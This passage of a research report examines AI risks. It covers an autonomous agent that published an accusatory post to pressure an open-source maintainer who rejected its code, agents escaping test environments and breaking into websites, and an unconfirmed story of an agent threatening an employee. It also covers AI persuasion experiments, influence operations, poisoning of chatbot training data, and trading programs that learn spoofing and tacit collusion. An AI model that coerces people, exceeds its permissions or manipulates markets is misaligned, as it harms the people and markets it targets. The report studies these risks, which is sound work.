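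### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent outside any laboratory tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives a model broad permissions to act. It used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate, to propose a minor speed improvement to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human contributor. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 12 February 2026).

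The post ran to about 1,100 words and drew on research into Shambaugh. Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, and cite it as a real-world warning sign. Strictly speaking, the post was not blackmail, because the agent gave up its leverage by publishing the material immediately instead of threatening to. The material was also not secret. Shambaugh called the post defamatory on his blog, but later told an interviewer that he did not consider it libellous.

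It is still unclear how much of this the agent did by itself. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, used GitHub's records to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the post appeared 8 hours in. No single person could have done all that by hand. But the post took only an hour or two to write, and the records don't rule out a short message from the operator during that time.

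The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator claimed to have sent the agent only brief messages, to have told it to answer comments without asking, and not to have seen the post before it appeared. The operator left the agent running for six days afterwards. In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. If the operator did direct it, this is a case of misuse and not evidence about the agent's propensity.

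The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent may have written parts of the file, since OpenClaw allows an agent to edit it.

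This case is the best available evidence against the objection that models misbehave only when researchers leave them no alternative. Nobody had threatened to shut the agent down, and it could have moved on to any of thousands of other projects. The case also supports the view that a model will play the role it is given. It can't be checked against the test results, because the operator switched between models from several companies and nobody has established which one wrote the post. The case also doesn't show how often agents do this, because nobody has counted the others that had a proposal rejected and did nothing.

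### Other reports from the real world

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that agents built on leading models also escaped their test environments and broke into real websites during security tests in 2026. These incidents are serious evidence that agents can exceed their permissions, but not that they would blackmail anyone.

The closest thing to a report of a real case is an investor's story, published by TechCrunch in January 2026, about an agent that threatened to expose an employee at an unnamed company. It may be true, since an agent with access to a mailbox could do this and tests show that some models would. But the story reached the public at least third-hand, without a transcript, the agent's instructions or the name of the model. Nobody can rule out that a person had told the agent to search for something damaging, or that a clumsy warning about improper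 emails was exaggerated into a threat in the retelling. The story also closely resembles Anthropic's famous test, which makes it easy to remember and repeat. Investors may also have a financial interest in such stories if they own shares in firms that sell protection against these agents.

An assessor should therefore give the anecdote little weight. Better cases may have gone unreported, because an employer whose software made the threat has as much reason as the victim to keep quiet. The company's records of what the agent read, was told and sent would settle most doubts about the story.

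## Measuring what AI adds to manipulation on social media

An influence operation has to make content, get people to see it, change what they think, and usually get them to act. Success at one of these steps is poor evidence of success at the next. AI has made content almost free to produce, and in experiments it changes people's views more than skilled human persuaders do. But most operations that investigators have caught struggled to reach an audience, and those that spread furthest relied mainly on methods older than AI.

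A Russian operation with AI-generated newsreaders shows how much these quantities can differ. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared them or that the media had cited them. In August 2025 its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation would look productive if judged by the number of videos and might look modestly successful if judged by views, but neither count shows whether any viewer changed their mind.

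### From botnets to swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI will change more than the volume of content. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

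Older networks of fake accounts lacked most of this. They repeated the same messages on fixed schedules to make a topic look popular, and platforms caught them because independent people rarely behave so alike. In the dispute over a new road from the start of this report, an old botnet might post one slogan from 300 accounts at nine in the morning. A swarm might include one account posing as a retired bus driver who has complained about the buses for months and another posing as a shopkeeper worried about parking. The two might argue with each other, and no single post would look suspicious.

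Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could shift a community's views without winning any argument. They present this as a possibility under certain conditions, not something they have observed.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, examines the risk in Africa. It finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The paper separates four levels of capability, which the table applies to the invented road dispute.

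| Level | What the AI does | In the road dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Drafts, translates or varies messages for people to post | A campaigner asks a chatbot for 50 versions of one complaint |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Keeps many accounts in character while people direct them | 300 "residents" post in different voices, following the campaigner's plan |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | The "residents" find that parking gets the most replies and switch to parking |
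| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate goals and redistributes the work | The "residents" drop the road and start to discredit the councillor who supports it |

A large volume of AI-written posts therefore doesn't show that a swarm exists. Schroeder and colleagues expect to see mixed operations first, where people supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement while models translate posts and write many variations of them. They consider the fourth level speculative.

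AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes an account posing as a local easier to spot. But the tools platforms use to detect manipulation are also worse in those languages, so it isn't clear that defenders benefit overall.

### What the IO Factory simulation found

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated social network, because releasing a swarm on a real town would be unethical. In the main runs, 10,000 simulated civilians read posts, wrote their own and followed one another. Another 1,000 agents ran a campaign among them, guided by a hidden manager. The campaign had ten phases, from studying the population to amplifying messages and adapting them. The researchers paired each run with one that had the same civilians but no campaign, and repeated each pair 13 times.

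The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and each rose by 0.13 more than in the matching runs. A second campaign tried to lower trust in public institutions, and that trust fell by 0.34 more than in the matching runs. About half of the civilians had at least one recorded interaction with a campaign account.

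The amount of discussion about a topic was a poor guide to how far opinions moved. By the end of the first campaign, about 3% of the civilians' posts were about trust in Russia and 1% were about eating insects, but opinion had shifted equally on both. An analyst who judged the campaign by discussion alone would have thought the message about Russia was far more successful.

These shifts are not estimates of what would happen to real people, because the researchers wrote the rule that turns a post into a change of opinion. Whenever a civilian encounters a relevant post, a language model scores it, and the program calculates

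change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Suppose a post scores 0.5 for persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.4, the update rate is 0.1 and the judge's confidence is 0.8. If the other weights are 1, a post that pushes downwards lowers the civilian's opinion by 0.016. The update rate is a setting, and doubling it would have roughly doubled the shifts. The statistical tests show that the effect is reliable within the simulator, and more runs would only make the estimate more precise.

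The campaign was also very large for its audience, with one agent for every ten civilians. In a country with 50 million social media users, the same ratio would mean five million fake accounts. Olejnik and colleagues state that they are not estimating real persuasion, so the simulation can't settle whether swarms work. It is useful for testing detection tools, since it records every step from a campaign's instructions to the posts that each civilian saw.

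### How far a conversation moves people

Experiments with real people can measure persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

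The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by an average of 11.8 points. An older version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6. That 3.2-point difference, which came from a change in training, is larger than the 1.6 points the researchers would expect from ten times as much computing power. Talking with GPT-4o moved people by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

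Tailoring arguments to each person's stated views, and in some versions to their age, politics and other details, added less than half a point on average. This weakens the common fear that AI manipulates mainly by exploiting personal data, at least for political arguments with strangers. The extortion cases are different, because a blackmailer needs a secret about a particular person.

Small models can also become persuasive. The researchers trained a scoring model to predict which of several possible replies would change the person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a good laptop. Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The researchers made the scoring model by training GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so an operator who copied the method exactly would still need an OpenAI account.

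Views about candidates may be harder to move than views about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk with models that argued for one of the two main candidates in a real election. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters in the United States 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had heard about both candidates for years.

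The American effect was still roughly four times that of the traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is indirect, since the advertisements were tested on other people in separate experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models and campaign advertisements side by side and also concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative. But Nature Asia notes that the voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. An influence operation hides this, which could make people less guarded. It also has to find people willing to talk to the AI, whereas the researchers could recruit them.

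#### The Reddit test

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. From late 2024 to early 2025 they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

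Their draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Forum users publicly mark comments that have changed their view, so the measure doesn't rely on survey answers. But the AI and human comments did not go to randomly chosen people, so part of the gap could come from which posts the researchers answered or how quickly they replied. The forum also removes the difficulty that most operations face, because everyone who posts there has promised to read the replies and consider changing their mind.

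The test is better evidence that AI accounts can pass as people. The members of a forum devoted to careful argument did not expose the experiment over several months. They had little reason to suspect one, but the targets of a real operation also have little reason to suspect it.

### AI against champion debaters

To judge what AI adds, an assessor needs to know how persuasive people are at the same task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 participants talked to a human or AI persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

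| Persuader | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

None of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

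The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most replies on social media are a sentence or two, so an AI in a public thread would probably be about as persuasive as a very good human debater.

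A very good debater is expensive, though. The researchers paid theirs £30 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a million conversations would cost £7 million in wages before bonuses. If a model could hold each conversation for 5 pence, an invented but plausible price, the total would be £50,000. Here, AI mainly increases the number of good conversations an operation can afford.

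When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An operation would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before a vote, or to keep talking to them. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

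In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to use many facts and pieces of evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce a larger share of false ones.

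The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Assuming roughly 25 and 10 claims, telling the model to use information gave participants about twice as many true claims (16 instead of 8) and more than four times as many false ones (9 or 10 instead of 2). A plausible explanation is that a model told to produce facts runs out of well-supported ones and then uses weaker ones.

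The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Another training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the later debating experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Training or instructing a model to persuade therefore often makes it less accurate, but doesn't have to.

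In those later experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that true and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. So although fact-checking would protect people from believing false claims, it would do little against a campaign that selects true facts to mislead.

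### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters politically when someone votes, donates or protests because of it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which required giving a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with one on a neutral topic.

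Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the conversations' effect on opinions had almost no correlation with their effect on signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised them by 16 points. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, and mostly got signatures from people who already agreed.

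An operation that wants a crowd outside a town hall may therefore only need to find people who are already angry and give them a time and a place, without convincing anyone. Studies that measure only opinions would miss this. But a signature takes a minute, and the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could get the same people to spend a Saturday at a protest.

Donations followed a similar pattern. In the last debating experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

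### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and an operation uses AI accounts to send private messages to 2 million of them. If 2% reply and stay for a full conversation, it has talked to 40,000 people, or 0.4% of the electorate. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other takes a vote from the first and gives one to the second, so

change in margin = 2 × share of voters who have a conversation × share of those who switch

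The experiments measured points on a scale, not votes, so for a rough estimate we generously assume that a one-point shift makes one person in a hundred switch their vote. The table uses the 1.9 points left after several months in the debating study, the 3.9 points for likely Trump voters and the 12.9 points measured immediately after a conversation.

| Share of voters who have a conversation | 1.9% switch | 3.9% switch | 12.9% switch |
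|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.015 points | 0.03 points | 0.10 points |
| 5% | 0.19 points | 0.39 points | 1.29 points |
| 20% | 0.76 points | 1.56 points | 5.16 points |

If the effect is the lasting one, 40,000 conversations would make 760 people switch and change the margin by 0.015 points, which would decide only an almost exact tie. To change the margin by 0.2 points, about what separated the candidates in Michigan in 2016, the operation would need roughly half a million conversations. At a response rate of 2%, it would have to message 25 million people, more than twice the number of voters.

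The number of conversations needed depends heavily on timing. If they took place the day before the vote and the full 12.9 points applied, about 78,000 would be enough. But nearly 4% of the 2 million people the operation messaged would then have to respond within a day or so, without the platform noticing.

The calculation leaves out opponents using the same tools, who could cancel much of the effect. It also assumes that the people who reply are typical, but many would be committed supporters who enjoy talking about politics. But a popular chatbot that leaned towards one candidate would be a much larger risk than a network of fake accounts, because people already come to it with questions and it would not have to find them. This would require influence over the chatbot itself.

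### What influence operations have done with AI

OpenAI rates the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, developed at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale measures how far content spreads, not how many people it convinces. A rating of 1 means that the content stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. A 4 means that it reached the established media, a 5 that a prominent person picked it up, and a 6 that it led to a change of policy or a risk of violence.

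None of the five operations that OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Two years later, campaigns from China that posed as Americans and criticised data centres and tariffs still scored only 1 and 2, CyberScoop reported.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that did better. OpenAI gave the Russian one, which it named Dark Clark, a 5, its highest rating so far. It gave the Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, a 4 for its articles and a 2 for its social media comments, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

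Dark Clark received its 5 for a hoax in Peru. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators wrote that they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who support Bandera.

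The operation also ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. These employees seem to have produced most of its original content, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes a fake recording from the May protests in Bolivia, in which an official of the state water company appeared to say the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

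AI played a surprisingly small part in this operation. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of the work involved making fake material with AI. Forging a letter to a school doesn't require a language model. The operation's rating, the highest OpenAI has ever given, is therefore weak evidence that AI increased its reach. AI may even have reduced its reach, because the reports written with ChatGPT helped OpenAI catch the operators.

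The Iranian operation allows a better comparison, because the same people used the same tools in two ways. They invented seven journalists and used AI to write and pitch long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or reprinted almost 100 of them. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. Part of the gap in the ratings comes from the scale itself, since placing an article in an established outlet is one way to earn a 4. But the gap is also consistent with the experiments. The operators had fluent text for both methods, and the articles spread further because editors put them in front of their outlets' readers.

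The operators' own figures are unreliable. The Russians took credit for events they had not caused, and the Iranians' internal reports used misleading calculations to exaggerate their success, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. People who run influence operations have a reason to exaggerate, since they want to impress their bosses. OpenAI checked some of the claims against public evidence, but it sees only what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages.

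### Whether attention and trust set the limit

Sceptics argue that influence operations are short of attention and trust, so making persuasive text cheaper to produce does little for them. Political content is already abundant, most people ignore most of it, and they are slow to trust strangers. The 2016 Russian campaign mostly reached people who already agreed with it. The researchers who ran the persuasion experiments share much of this doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them, and that few people outside a paid study will discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes.

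Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour limited the 2016 Russian campaign. They argue that an AI swarm could maintain thousands of convincing characters, test every message and work around the clock, which the campaign's staff could not do. They add that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, so its lack of effect on votes doesn't prove that it failed.

The reply is more convincing about trust than about attention. An account that spends a year helping its neighbours find plumbers may earn trust that slogans could not, and AI makes such accounts cheap to run. But people have limited time to read, and a thousand new accounts would compete for it with each other as well as with existing accounts. No published experiment has tested whether AI accounts can build a large, loyal following of people who would otherwise have ignored them, so for now the sceptics have the better evidence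 on mass persuasion.

But some attacks need little attention. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass a journalist or politician with thousands of accounts that respond to whatever the target does. Such a campaign only has to reach its target, who can hardly avoid it, and it succeeds if that person withdraws from public life. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data and chatbots will repeat them.

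Operators can also reach people through someone who already has an audience, as the Iranians did. By one estimate that Schroeder and colleagues cite, 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits how many people fake accounts can reach directly. But those who are online include many of the journalists, teachers and officials whom others listen to, and radio can carry a false story to people who never saw the original post. A reporter who treats social media as a measure of public opinion is therefore a far more valuable target than an ordinary user.

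### How AI companies and the EU classify the risk

Major AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model, but they disagree about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, in a revision that limited the tracked categories to severe harms that are measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse like those described above.

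Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold is a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

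The evidence partly supports both approaches. Pre-release tests can measure how persuasive a model is, and the results have changed quickly enough to justify repeating the tests. But they would not have predicted the hoax in Peru, which required no unusual persuasive ability. Investigations can catch an operation like that if the operators use the company's own service. If they use only open models on their own computers, only the platforms that host their accounts would have a chance of noticing.

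## Testing whether trading agents manipulate or destabilise markets

An AI with a trading account could mislead other traders just by placing orders, because everyone watching the market can see them. It wouldn't have to find an audience, as a fake social media account does. In simulations, programs that learn by trial and error have discovered spoofing, made higher profits than competition should allow without communicating with each other, and rushed to sell at the same time. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a crisis in a real market to any of these behaviours. Agents built on language models have behaved differently from these simpler programs.

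### How spoofing works

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Each is a limit order, an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. It stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. The best bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, and the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. Many traders also compare the two sides of the book, because the price tends to rise when buyers want far more shares than sellers offer. A common measure is

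imbalance = (B − A) / (B + A)

where B is the number of shares in buy orders and A is the number in sell orders.

Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $10.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.02, so the imbalance is zero. A trader who owns 500 shares places orders to buy 4,000 more at $9.99. The imbalance jumps to 0.67, other traders expect a rise, and the best bid climbs to $10.04. The trader sells the 500 shares at that price, making $20 more than they would have a minute earlier, and cancels the orders for 4,000. The bid then drops back to $10.00, and the buyers have overpaid by 4 cents a share because of the false demand.

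The trader also risks having to buy the 4,000 shares if a large seller arrives before the price has moved. A fall to $9.95 would then cost the trader $160, as much as eight successful tricks bring in.

Cancelling an order is normal. Market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell, cancel and replace their orders whenever prices change. Each step in the example is legal by itself, so spoofing can be recognised only by the sequence of steps and the reason for them.

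### Programs that learn to spoof

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that have earned the highest rewards. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used this method to model what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a program would start spoofing if its owner asked only for profit.

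Byrd's simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Ten were fast traders that predicted prices from the imbalance in the order book, so a spoofer could fool them. The learning agent could buy, sell, place orders slightly below the best bid, cancel them or wait. Its reward was the profit from each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. Byrd also trained a detector on the orders of a program written to spoof. The detector gave each sequence of 20 actions a score from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

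| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.00 |
| Learning agent that can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.84 |
| Learning agent with all actions | $61,764 | 0.76 |
| The same agent, steered by the detector | About $20,000 to $22,000 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The agent that was allowed every action learned to spoof without any hint that manipulation was possible, and it earned about 150 times as much as the restricted agent. Most of its profit came from the fast traders.

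This is good evidence that the pursuit of profit alone can lead a program to spoof, but weak evidence of how often it would. One of the agent's ready-made actions placed the kind of order a spoofer needs, honest trading paid very little, and the fast traders kept relying on the order book however much they lost. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, concludes from this and similar studies that spoofing by agents arises often. But researchers built these markets to find out whether spoofing could arise, so the studies can't show how often it does.

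The last row of the table shows a simple attempt to steer the agent away from spoofing. Byrd reduced the agent's reward, or made an action less likely, whenever the detector recognised spoofing. The steered agent still earned about 40 times as much as honest trading, and the fast traders still lost heavily. Some of that profit may have come from misleading conduct that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage what the detector recognises.

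Language models usually don't learn from profits in the market where they trade, so these results may not apply to them. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions. Its rules for detecting suspicious conduct flagged only self-trades, in which a model's new order matched one it had already placed. Each session lasted only 12 simulated minutes, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would do after training on its profits.

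A language model could also help a trader manipulate people outside the order book. According to *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), later work by Byrd showed that a learning trader can use a language model to influence the traders it deals with.

### Collusion without communication

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. People usually have to talk to each other to arrange this. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs could collude without communicating.

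In the model, a few speculators know what an asset is really worth. They want to buy when it is cheap, but buying raises the price, which reduces their profit. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

| What the two speculators do | Price rise | First one's profit | Second one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
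| Compete: each buys 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Hold back: each buys 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| First one cheats: buys 4,500 against 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back than if they compete, but each has an incentive to cheat. Holding back also leaves the price $6 below the true value instead of $4, so everyone else trades at a less accurate price.

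Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much every possible trade is worth in every situation. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the value of future profit relative to present profit. The program usually chooses the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses one at random, which it does less often as training goes on. It receives only the last price, the last true value and the current true value, and has no information about its competitors.

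The programs earned profits above the competitive level under a wide range of conditions. When others did little random trading, the programs did this by punishing cheating. The last price then shows whether anyone bought too much, and the programs learned to trade cautiously after a small price move and aggressively after a large one. In the example, cheating gains $2,250 once but loses $2,000 in each round of competition that follows, so two such rounds make it unprofitable.

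The programs learn this punishment through trial and error, without planning it. Early in training, aggressive trades look best because the other programs are still trading at random. Once all of them trade aggressively, the estimated profits from those trades fall. Occasional random trades then reveal that caution is more profitable after a small price move. Since caution also keeps price moves small, the pattern sustains itself. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

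With a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy to expose a cheat, but the programs still collude because of an error in how they learn. Suppose a program makes a large purchase just as random buyers push up the price. It loses a lot of money, lowers its estimate of what large purchases earn and stops making them, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. If random sellers had instead made the purchase look better than it was, the program would have repeated it and corrected the estimate. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, all the programs become too cautious, and together they profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

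Reducing random trading would not reliably prevent collusion, because it weakens the kind caused by the learning error but strengthens the kind sustained by punishment. Having more speculators reduces both kinds. Whichever way the programs colluded, the market became less liquid, which generally means it is harder to trade without moving the price. Prices also reflected less of what the speculators knew.

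Prices in the simulations were less accurate, whether or not the cause is called collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, so it requires intent. This is a fair point about the word, and Dou and colleagues accept that the learning error may not count as collusion in the sense used in earlier research.

A newer simulation by the same researchers is more worrying for market stability. According to slides that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, programs that could plan ahead learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing a crash-like fall. The slides also say that early theoretical work suggests humans may still have an advantage over trading programs in many cases.

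There is less evidence about language models. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Agrawal and others in which language models acted as sellers in simulated auctions. They tended to collude more when they could communicate directly, and the tendency varied between models. But poor prices alone don't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents settled on the competitive price less reliably than markets of people.

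### Many agents reacting alike

Agents could also do damage without manipulating anyone, if many of them sell at once. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of misreading the day's news and selling. If their errors are independent, about ten sell each day, which the market can absorb. If all 100 run on the same model and make the same error, they all sell together on about one day in ten.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a bulletin from the European Central Bank that gives the researchers' own views, compared Q-learning programs with language models in a simulated run on an investment fund. As Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues explain in *Ex Machina*, the full paper, the fund had 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them were AI agents that could redeem (cash in) their share. An agent that redeemed received 1.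 An agent that stayed received

payoff = (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2 × θ

where W is the number of agents who redeem and θ is the strength of the economy, from 0.4 to 1. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling in a hurry, since the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if no agent redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 do, so each agent should do whatever it expects the others to do. When θ is below 0.5, every agent should redeem, and when θ is above about 0.77, every agent should stay.

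Both kinds of agent got these clear cases right. For values of θ between them, the Q-learning programs all switched from redeeming to staying at the same level, while some language models redeemed and others stayed. Every language-model investor was a copy of DeepSeek-R1 with the same instructions and the minimum randomness setting, yet the copies made different predictions about what the others would do.

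The researchers then added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing to those who stayed. They set the probability of survival to θ, which left the average payoff the same. The language models behaved as before, but the Q-learning programs now all redeemed even when the economy was strong.

The cause resembles the learning error in the collusion experiments. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth about 1.05 on average even if all the others redeem. At the experiment's learning rate, one failure lowers a program's estimate of that value to about 0.94. Redeeming always returns 1, so the program redeems and rarely tries staying again.

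The copies of the language model split in their choices, which weakens the simple argument that agents running on one model will all react alike. But the researchers tested only one model, in three rounds, and gave the copies no frightening headline or falling price to react to. The copies acted more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ.

### The Bank of England's position

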